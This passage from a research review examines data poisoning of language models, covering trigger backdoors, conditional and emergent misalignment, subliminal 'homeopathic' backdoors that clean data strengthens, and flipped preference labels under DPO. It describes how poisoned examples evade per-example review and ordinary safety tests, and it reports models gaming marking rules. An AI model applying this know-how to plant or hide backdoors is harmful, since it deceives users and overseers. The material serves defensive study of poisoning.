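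The fading also suggests that the required number of corrupted examples might start to rise with N in very large files. In a shuffled file of 100,000 with 50 corrupted examples, the model sees one about every 2,000 examples, too often to forget the behaviour in between. In a file of many millions, it might forget. The pretraining results make this less worrying, since the largest model saw only about one corrupted document per billion tokens and still learned the backdoor. But for fine-tuning, the required share has been shown to keep shrinking only up to 100,000 examples, and anything beyond that is extrapolation.

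Finally, *m*₀ depends on the training recipe. Reducing the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of corrupted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The Llama runs used a fairly high learning rate, and fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples cut accuracy on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering in the expected format. A model trained more gently would probably tolerate more corrupted examples. This would raise the tolerated share by some factor at every file size, but the share would still shrink as the file grows.

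The order of the training examples also matters. Corrupted examples did the most damage when spread evenly through the file, as ordinary shuffling does. When they were placed at the end of training, it took around 100 to have much effect, and they did very little if the learning rate fell steadily to the end. A provider can't exploit this directly, because it doesn't know which examples to move.

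### Harmful answers without a trigger

The damage from openly harmful examples also seems to depend on their number rather than their share. In *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that filters customer data. They aligned the base version of Llama 3 8B themselves, then fine-tuned it on maths problems mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table lists their runs without the defence, ordered by the number of harmful examples.

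| Harmful examples | File size | Share | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 16.2% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 38.7% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 55.7% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 63.2% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 57.3% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 71.3% |

The harm rate rose by 47 points while the share of harmful examples stayed at 10%. With τ at 50%, a 10% share is safe in a file of 1,000 examples but unsafe in a file of 2,000. Ordering the six runs by their number of harmful examples also orders them by harm, with one exception. In the larger file, 250 harmful examples did more damage than 300 in the smaller one, so the additional clean data didn't dilute their effect.

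The added maths problems may also have contributed to the loss of safety. The file of 2,500 examples gives the model two and a half times as many training steps as the file of 1,000, and maths problems alone can weaken safety in some models. The runs don't isolate this effect because the number of harmful examples grew along with the number of clean ones. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples among 2,400 clean ones would help to separate the two effects.

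Neither number predicts much unless the starting model is known. In the 2026 experiments by Ham, Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, led to a harm rate of 75.2% on the same kind of test, compared with 16.2% in the 2025 runs by Ham, Choi and colleagues. The model in the 2025 runs had already learned to refuse requests from BeaverTails, the source of the test prompts, which probably explains part of the gap. With less of this earlier safety training, the harm rate at the same 10% share was as high as 48.1%.

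### When the share is the right measure

The share matters when clean and corrupted examples compete over the same behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study the loss of general quality when part of a pretraining set is corrupted. Their model minimises the loss on Huber's mixture,

(1 − ε)L_P + εL_Q,

where L_P is the average loss on clean data and L_Q the average loss on corrupted data. N doesn't appear, so a model that trains all the way to the minimum ends up in a place that depends on ε alone. If both losses are smooth and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum, the weights shift in proportion to ε and the loss of quality grows like ε². In real pretraining runs, the increase in perplexity on clean text did follow a power of ε. The power wasn't a whole number, however, and it changed with model size and training time, so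 even here the share isn't the whole story.

The proof requires the clean loss to rise in every direction away from its minimum, so that clean data penalise any change. A backdoor probably breaks this condition, because clean data never contain the trigger and so barely penalise a change in what the model does after it. Even a tiny share of corrupted data can then teach the model the backdoor fully, given enough training steps.

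Mixing wrong answers with right answers to the same kinds of question is closer to the case that Halder and colleagues analyse. In the GPT-4o experiments on health, finance and law, each correct answer worked against the incorrect ones, so it is reasonable to report the results by the share of wrong answers. But all of those runs used 6,000 examples, so they don't show whether 25% wrong answers would have the same effect in a file of 60,000.

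A backdoor also tends to stay better hidden when the share of clean data is higher. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 31 of the 36 backdoored models with at least as many clean examples as corrupted ones misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the corrupted examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. In Tan and colleagues' runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers without the trigger fell from about 15% to almost none when the file grew from 1,000 examples to 2,500 and the number of corrupted examples stayed the same. Adding clean data can therefore improve a model's result on an ordinary safety test without removing the backdoor.

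For the firm with 100 corrupted examples among 10,000, the right measure depends on what the examples contain. If they give outdated refund policies, their share of the firm's refund answers matters, and adding correct refund answers is a sensible remedy. If they all carry the same trigger, 100 is already about twice the number needed for a simple backdoor, and another 10,000 ordinary support answers would probably make little difference.

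## When clean data hides or strengthens the effect

A firm that suspects its fine-tuning file contains bad examples might add more good ones. Souly and colleagues found that this does little against a simple backdoor. In experiments from 2026, extra clean data sometimes made a model worse, and ordinary tests missed some of the remaining harm. These results contradict the fourth and fifth premises behind a single tolerated share of corrupted data.

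### Harm that appears under a coding prompt

In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They did this with the questions alone and again with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That prompt contains no harmful request, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it.

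| Test | Insecure code in the file | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | Every mix up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With the limit τ at 10%, neither model breaks down on the plain questions at any mix up to 90% insecure code, but both break down at 20% or lower with the coding prompt. Even models trained on data with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers with that prompt. In an earlier test, GPT-4o gave no malicious answers after training on 90% faulty code, but the test used general moral questions, so the result may be due as much to the questions as to the model.

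GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt hardly changes as the share of insecure code rises from 20% to 90%. As with harmful answers mixed with maths problems, this is probably because the clean examples are of a different kind. They contain little code, so nearly all the code in the file is insecure at any share.

Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad part of the training data. Under the coding prompt, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views even on topics unrelated to code. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate of misalignment, so the exact wording of the prompt wasn't critical. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, behaved the same way. When the researchers trained it on bad security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner was enough to bring out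 the misalignment.

These tests also weaken the earlier evidence that insecure code is harmless when the training examples present it as teaching material. After such training, GPT-4.1 passed the plain questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

### Clean examples of the same form

General chat looks nothing like insecure code, so a model might easily tell the two apart. The researchers therefore also tried clean and corrupted examples of the same form. They trained both models on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish.

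When 20% of its fine-tuning recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts from a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of prompts about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave none when the same prompts left out the sea. It also scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, so a customer who ran that benchmark would not have seen the problem. The clean recipes hid the misalignment less completely in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several questions that didn't mention the sea when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

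Average misalignment rates rose with the share of bad data in both experiments. But when a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the rate under the coding prompt peaked at a middle share of insecure code and fell at a higher share. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

Training on clean data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. The researchers further trained a GPT-4o model, previously fine-tuned on insecure code alone, on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Its misalignment rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate on the plain questions but low enough to pass most limits a customer might set. The remaining bad answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained even after training on 43,000 chat examples.

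### Why general clean data leaves the harm in place

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) reproduced the pattern in Qwen2.5 7B with bad advice instead of code. In one set of runs, each file held 600 pieces of bad advice and 5,400 helpful conversations, so ε was 10%. The researchers asked the models the usual open questions, then asked them again after one sentence in which the user described a situation related to the bad advice. They also asked directly for advice in that field. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

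| Bad advice in the file | Open questions | With one related sentence | Direct requests for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.1% | 11.5% | 83.3% |
| Legal | 2.4% | 16.9% | 82.9% |
| Medical | 1.7% | 22.0% | 95.5% |

The last column would worry most customers more than the others. A file with 10% bad medical advice produced a model that nearly always gave bad medical advice, because the other 90% contained little or nothing to correct that advice. Yet the same model's rate of emergent misalignment on the usual test was 1.7%.

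Mai and Kaczér describe this as a spurious correlation. In a dataset with bad security advice, prompts that mention a security problem have bad answers, and the other prompts have good ones. The model can therefore fit the data by misbehaving whenever security comes up, whatever the user asks. Adding more general chat doesn't discourage this, because it never pairs security with a good answer.

To test the explanation, they added safety examples equal to 20% of the file. With ordinary safety examples, the rates with the related sentence were still 7.5% to 18.3%. When half of the added examples were copies that began or ended with a sentence from a random prompt in the file, the rates fell to between 2.0% and 4.1%. In another set of runs, where the files held only bad advice, copies without such a sentence didn't help, so the improvement came from the sentence rather than the repetition.

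The subject of the sentence mattered less than the explanation suggests. In the 10% files, fewer than 80 of the 600 copies included a sentence from a bad example. The model may have learned to misbehave partly in response to any personal situation placed before a request. If so, good answers to unrelated situations would correct some of that.

### Hidden harm without any clean data

Clean data may not be necessary to hide misalignment. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models on bad medical advice alone. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of open-ended questions with that instruction and at most 1.0% without it. Saxena calls this semantic containment because rewording the instruction weakened the effect but did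 not remove it.

Adding clean medical advice made little difference. In Qwen 2.5 14B, adding all 423 clean examples changed the rate from 22.8% to 18.5% with the instruction and from 0.0% to 0.5% without it. Saxena concludes that mixing good and bad data plays no role in the containment. But there were 1,247 harmful examples, so the corrupted share never fell below about 75%, and the experiment provides little evidence about files that are mostly clean.

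Clean data did matter with risky financial advice. Without any, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 16.25% of questions that lacked the instruction, and a small amount of clean data cut this to 2.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 13.75% to 6.25%. All of Saxena's finance percentages are multiples of 1.25, which suggests 80 answers per figure. Qwen would then have gone from 13 misaligned answers to 2, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while Llama's drop from 11 to 5 could be chance. So a distinctive cue can sometimes hide the misalignment without clean data, and clean data seems to help more when the cue alone doesn't separate the bad examples from everything else.

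### Dilution that creates a backdoor

In the experiments described so far, the corrupted examples did harm with or without clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found corrupted examples that had almost no effect unless the training data also included clean ones. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection to the trait. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, using only digits, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered chat questions in German, even when the user was Michael.

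Clarke and colleagues then added lists that the ordinary Qwen3-8B had written for other users. With 100,000 of these clean lists in the file, the new model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English. The added lists reduced the corrupted share from 100% to under 5%, while the number of corrupted examples stayed at 5,000.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. A model trained on only the 5,000 corrupted lists, for as many steps as the model trained on the largest mixture, still gave no German answers. More corrupted data would not have had the same effect either, since training on 100,000 corrupted lists alone produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

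With the file fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate was 0% when the lists were all clean or all corrupted, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were corrupted. A repeat with new data peaked at 35%, at a lower rate, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Answering in German is harmless, but a similar effect occurred with misalignment. The corrupted examples were answers that gamed a stated marking rule, such as a definition stuffed with keywords because the rule rewarded them. Each came with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't adopt it in general. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

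All the files held 970 examples. When every example was corrupted, 6.7% of the model's answers to open questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% (194 examples) were corrupted, the rate was 15.7% after the same number of training steps. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate for the 20% file was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model.

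These rates are modest and come from the worst point in each training run. The effect was much larger in a second misalignment experiment, which used number lists from a model that Clarke and colleagues had trained to be misaligned only when talking to Michael. New models trained on 100,000 of its lists for Michael gave him misaligned answers 6.4% of the time. The rate was 70% for models trained on 4,743 such lists and 95,257 clean ones.

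### Hiding and strengthening in one classifier

In a small image classifier, clean data both hid and strengthened the effect of corrupted data. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the corner of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained the classifier on these and 2,000 correctly labelled digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test digits from those four classes, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, that rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never classified digits from the four classes as 7 without the patch.

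The classifier trained without the clean digits labeled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, an error that any accuracy test would catch. Adding the clean digits removed this error but left the patch working, and it extended the patch's effect to classes that the corrupted data did not cover.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that every corrupted example in the German experiment has two features, a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael). Either could account for the trait, and it's impossible to tell which one does from the corrupted examples alone.

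Let θ be the strength of the trait in the corrupted examples, and let *b*_task and *b*_trig be the parts of it that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. The explanation treats training as ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients. It picks the two parts that minimise

n_p(θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig)² + q·n_c·*b*_task² + a·*b*_task² + c·*b*_trig².

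Here n_p is the number of corrupted examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the task, to 1, when they are examples of exactly the same task. The constant a sets the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and c sets the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a whole type of request is a stronger signal than a single name and the model can respond to it with a smaller change.

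The first term is the error on the corrupted examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which contain the task but not the trait. At the minimum,

n_p(θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig) = (a + q·n_c)·*b*_task = c·*b*_trig.

Solving for L = *b*_trig/θ, the fraction of the trait attributed to the trigger, gives

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

An ordinary chat question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so L determines how much of the trait appears in the answer. Clarke and colleagues chose the table's values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, for illustration.

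| Corrupted (n_p) | Clean (n_c) | Similarity (q) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | not applicable | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0 | not applicable | 3% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 1 | 81% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

In the first row, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3. The model attributes 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger, and the task's share doesn't show in chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. In the second row, 100,000 clean lists are evidence against the task causing the trait. The last term of the denominator shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and most of the trait moves to the trigger. The fourth row shows that adding corrupted examples can't do this, because they never separate the task from the trigger.

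Measurements of the trained models' internal activity fit this account. In a model trained only on corrupted lists, the activity for prompts from Michael had shifted towards German about 14% as far as it does with an instruction to answer in German. For other names, the figure was 7%. After training on the mixture, it was 82% for Michael and close to zero for the others.

The formula gets the shapes of the curves right but not all the details. For a file of fixed size, it puts the peak at a corrupted share of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the clean examples match perfectly. A peak at 30% implies that q is about 0.18, which seems low for clean examples that are also lists of numbers written on request. The formula also can't explain why Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 corrupted lists with no clean data.

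### Which clean data has the effect

Unrelated clean data has a q of zero, so the clean term drops out of the formula and L doesn't change. Maths problems and general instructions contain no information about whether number lists go with German answers. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with instructions from Alpaca, the German rate was 0%. When they replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the Alpaca answers.

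The misalignment experiment was less clear-cut. With 20% corrupted examples, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matching clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca and 6.0% with maths problems, compared with 6.7% with no clean data. Alpaca's general instructions may overlap enough with the short writing and coding tasks in the corrupted examples to raise the rate slightly.

Clean examples that contain the trigger should have the opposite effect. In the regression, good answers to prompts that contain the trigger but not the task add to c. Adding 5,000 of them to the second row of the table would raise c to 6,500 and cut L from 76% to 42%. This fits Mai and Kaczér's result that good answers helped once they came with the right kind of context. A firm deciding what to add to its file should therefore care more about which features its clean data shares with the bad examples than about how much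 clean data it has. But the firm usually doesn't know which examples are bad.

### How far the strengthening effect reaches

When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger names from all the examples in the German experiment, the German rate fell to 0% in each of the nine settings they tried. They also found that clean data did not strengthen the effect of risky financial advice, which misaligned the model on its own. The clean data mostly confined that misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

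Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly always trained adapters instead of the full weights. The researchers built the corrupted data themselves, usually with the name Michael as the trigger. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model or in a file that a real customer assembled.

Real files may contain accidental triggers, though. If one contractor starts every prompt with the same template and also makes most of the mistakes, the template could act as the trigger in place of the name. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar possibility for models trained on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those specialised models has a bad trait, its subject area could become the trigger.

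A minimum number of corrupted examples was also necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began answering Michael in German at about 500 corrupted lists and never did so at 400. Enough clean data can also weaken the effect. With 500 corrupted lists, German answers peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs when the file had 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% when it had 200,000 and only about one batch in three contained a corrupted list.

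The minimum can be much lower for other traits. Clarke and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to give Michael bird names out of use since the 19th century, which made it answer his other questions in the manner of that period. With 600 old names, clean examples raised the rate of such answers from 8.1% to 71.9%. In files of 5,000 examples, 100 old names were enough for a rate of at least 39%. The judge model was lenient, and only about half of the similar Gemma answers it had accepted showed a consistent 19th-century character when checked by hand. Even so, the firm with 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 can't assume it is below the minimum.

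### Harmless examples that add up to a harmful file

A reviewer who read the number lists one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. Training a test model on the corrupted lists alone wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the backdoor needs the clean lists. An example's harm can therefore depend on the rest of the file, so any method that scores examples separately may miss it.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment without any corrupted examples in the usual sense. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 examples in which a behaviour was appropriate, such as choosing animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as workplace decisions about men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%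 before training to 29.2–51.1% after it. Similarly, training on advice to share research data made the models careless with private data.

The change hardly showed up on the usual questions for emergent misalignment, where rates were at most 2.0%. General safety examples didn't reliably prevent it, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one, whereas good answers about the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues had a language model write pairs of training and test questions meant to be confusable, so ordinary files probably do less damage. But a judge model had approved every training example, so by that count ε was zero, and a provider relying on it would have expected no harm from corruption.

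### Curves with more than one crossing

A tolerance curve that rises and then falls has no single threshold. In the experiment with gamed marking rules, if τ is 10% under the inoculation prompt, the model passes when none of the fine-tuning examples are corrupted, fails when 20% are, and passes again when all of them are. Replacing four-fifths of the bad examples in the fully corrupted file with good ones would therefore turn a passing model into a failing one.

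The breakdown point still exists in such cases, but it is harder to find. Someone who tested only the two extremes of the German experiment would see 0% twice and could reasonably conclude that the lists were harmless. To find the breakdown point, researchers have to test several shares in between, with the same kind of clean data that the customer will use.

They also have to choose the test prompts carefully. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, the plain questions gave a nearly flat curve, while the coding prompt gave one that was above 20% for most of its length. The first curve is flat mainly because of the questions used. A customer can reduce this problem by also testing the model on prompts that imitate each source of data in the file, which doesn't require knowing which source is bad. Such tests would probably have exposed the insecure code and the poisonous recipes, but they are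 much less likely to find a planted trigger that occurs in a few dozen prompts out of thousands.

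## Corrupted preference labels

Preference training is the form of fine-tuning that most closely matches the classical problem of contaminated data. If a fraction ε of the pairs have flipped labels, so that the worse answer is marked as better, the dataset is Huber's mixture, and the flipped pairs come from the bad distribution Q.

### How a flipped pair enters the loss

Suppose the label records answer *a* as better than answer *b*. DPO compares how far training has raised each answer's probability π above its value π₀ in the frozen reference model:

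*z* = β · (log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] − log[π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)]).

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss on the pair is

L(*z*) = −log *u*, where *u* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Flipping the label swaps *a* and *b*, which turns *z* into −*z* and *u* into 1 − *u*.

Each pair pushes *z* upward with a force of 1 − *u*. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so *u* is 1/2 for every pair, and clean and flipped pairs push equally hard. Once the model assigns 99% probability to the correct preference, a clean pair pushes with a force of 0.01 and a flipped pair pushes the other way with a force of 0.99, so it takes 99 clean pairs to balance one flipped pair.

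### Random flips and the one-half limit

Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer *a*. If each label flips independently with probability ε, and *p* is the true preference, then the share of labels favouring *a* is

(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − 1/2).

With enough data, DPO learns this share instead of *p*. Random flips therefore multiply the preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. The table shows this effect for *p* = 90%. Its last column is based on *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), which found that undoing the shrinkage takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

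| Flip rate | Labels favouring the better answer | Learned *z* | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Random flips at a rate ε below one half weaken a preference but never reverse it. At one half, each label is equally likely to favor either response, whatever people prefer. No method can overcome this limit using the labels alone, because a preference *p* with flip rate ε produces the same distribution of labels as the opposite preference, 1 − *p*, with flip rate 1 − ε.

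If the firm's 10,000 examples were preference pairs and 100 had randomly flipped labels, a 90% preference would fall to 89.2%, which hardly matters. But the limit applies separately to each kind of question. Suppose 150 of the pairs concern requests for another customer's data, and one contractor misread the instructions for that topic and flipped the labels on 100 of them. Two-thirds of the labels on that topic are wrong, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer there, although ε is still 1%.

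### What attacks on preference data needed

The best-known figures come from Llama 2 models and are now mostly of historical interest. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) used about 42,500 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, adding a trigger to some of them and flipping their labels. Corrupting 0.5% of the pairs cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Transferring the backdoor to the chat model through reinforcement learning required corrupting about 5% of the pairs, or more than 2,000. One likely reason is that an attacker who flips labels can't choose what the model writes during reinforcement learning.

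DPO has no second stage, and it proved easier to corrupt. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to compare flipping random pairs with flipping the most influential pairs, identified using a cleanly trained copy of the model. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with the trigger after the most influential 0.5% of pairs were flipped, about the same as after 4% were flipped at random. Flipping 0.5% at random gave a score of only 2.26. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Flipping the most influential 25% of pairs did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random.

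*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on preference data in which 3% of the pairs favoured mentioning a particular name, such as Tesla, after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 for Qwen1.5 14B, and larger models weren't consistently safer. The same attack, with the same data and the same share of corrupted pairs, can therefore have very different effects depending on the model.

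They also varied the share *r* of corrupted pairs from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama 3 8B, the frequency *f* of the name Tesla roughly followed log *f* = 143*r* − 7.4, so each extra percentage point of corruption multiplied it by about four. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no corruption, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Someone who tested only a few shares could easily mistake this smooth curve for a threshold. The small effect at low shares seems to contradict, at least for this model, Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially alter a model.

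The choice of training algorithm mattered less than the choice of model. When the trigger was meant to make Llama 2 7B less helpful or less harmless, the model's quality score fell by 30.0 points under DPO and by 28.6 under a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels. The smallest fall was 22.7 points, under IPO, which uses a squared loss, but the IPO model also behaved less normally without the trigger.

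More recent results show partial effects at 10% corruption. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), after DPO on 2,000 examples, a model chose the planted answer on about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all the corrupted training pairs, but that this preference carried over only partly to new prompts. A possible reason is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely.

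These experiments don't show whether the number of flipped labels matters or their share of the data. Some theory exists for log-linear models, in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that each flip in such a model shifts the total gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β. To make the model settle on a chosen target, the flips must cancel the clean data's gradient *G* at that target, so the attacker needs at least |*G*|/(2β) flips. Because *G* is a sum over all N clean pairs, it normally grows in proportion to N, and so does the minimum number of flips.

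For ordinary preferences, the share of corrupted labels is probably the right measure, as it is when right and wrong answers compete over the same questions. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for attackers who add pairs. The bound offers little reassurance against a trigger, because ordinary clean pairs do little to counteract one. Published attacks may also flip more labels than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a way to produce the same reward model with fewer flips.

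### Correcting for a known flip rate

A provider that knows ε can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the loss on each pair with

[(1 − ε)L(*z*) − εL(−*z*)]/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 10% this is 1.125 L(*z*) − 0.125 L(−*z*). To see why it works, take a clean pair with margin *z*. Its label survives with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, so its average corrected loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(*z*) − εL(−*z*)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(−*z*) − εL(*z*)]}/(1 − 2ε).

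The two L(−*z*) terms cancel. The coefficient of L(*z*) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so after division by 1 − 2ε the average is L(*z*), the loss on clean data. The correction also adds noise. At ε = 49% the weights are 25.5 and 24.5, so the useful signal is a small difference between two large terms.

In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 for positivity, while the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. But the corrected loss used the true flip rate. In practice, they recommend tuning this rate by cross-validation, which is harder when the validation labels are also unreliable.

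### A loss that discounts extreme pairs

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, take a different approach, called Hölder-DPO, which doesn't need ε in advance. DPO's loss, −log *u*, grows without limit as *u* approaches zero, so a model pays heavily for finding any label improbable. Hölder-DPO comes from a family of measures of fit, the Hölder divergences, that are more forgiving. Its loss on each pair is

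−(1 + γ)*u*^γ + γ*u*^(1+γ).

With the default γ = 2, the loss is −3*u*² + 2*u*³, which falls from 0 at *u* = 0 to −1 at *u* = 1 and has zero slope at both ends. Differentiating it gives a push on *z* of 6*u*²(1 − *u*)². The table compares this push with those from the other two losses.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Push under DPO | Push under noise-corrected DPO, ε = 30% | Push under Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
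|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.0006 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.0006 |

Once the model has learned the right order, flipped pairs are in the bottom rows. DPO caps their push at 1, much as Huber's estimator caps the influence of an outlier. Under Hölder-DPO, the push falls back to zero as the label becomes less probable, which statisticians call redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a flipped pair's influence under Hölder-DPO approaches zero as the pair becomes more extreme, and that DPO and four of its variants, including the noise-corrected one, lack this property.

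The theorem covers only the influence function, the rate at which the learned weights change when the first small amount of contamination enters, so it doesn't establish a breakdown point. The one-half limit also remains. When several labels answer the same question, the table's symmetry means that clean and flipped labels always push the model equally hard, so it moves toward complete preference for the majority label. If 90% of people prefer *a* and 30% of labels flip, DPO learns a preference of 66%, noise-corrected DPO recovers 90%, and Hölder-DPO moves toward 100%. Hölder-DPO's behavior is fine for clear-cut safety labels but erases real disagreement over matters of taste. If most of the labels on a topic are flipped, it moves toward 100% preference for the wrong answer.

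### Estimating the flip rate from the data

Hölder-DPO can also estimate ε without any clean data. The idea is to let the model account for only a fraction of the dataset and then find the fraction that fits best. Their formula simplifies to

1 − ε̂ = (Σ*u*)(Σ*u*^γ)/(N · Σ*u*^(1+γ)),

where ε̂ is the estimate and the sums run over all N pairs. If the model gives 80 of 100 labels the same high probability and the other 20 a probability of zero, the estimate is exactly 20%. The pairs with the lowest *u* are then the suspected flips.

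Labels alone are not enough to determine ε, because a 90% preference with 10% of labels flipped produces the same label frequencies as a clean 82% preference. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore assume that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. When that is roughly true, the estimate is good. With γ = 2, 80 clean pairs at *u* = 0.9 and 20 flipped ones at 0.1 give 17.6%, close to the true 20%. If the answers are harder to tell apart, so that the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the same 20 flips give an estimate of only 3.4%. The estimate can also be too high. A dataset with no flips, half at 0.95 and half at 0.55, gives 11.7%.

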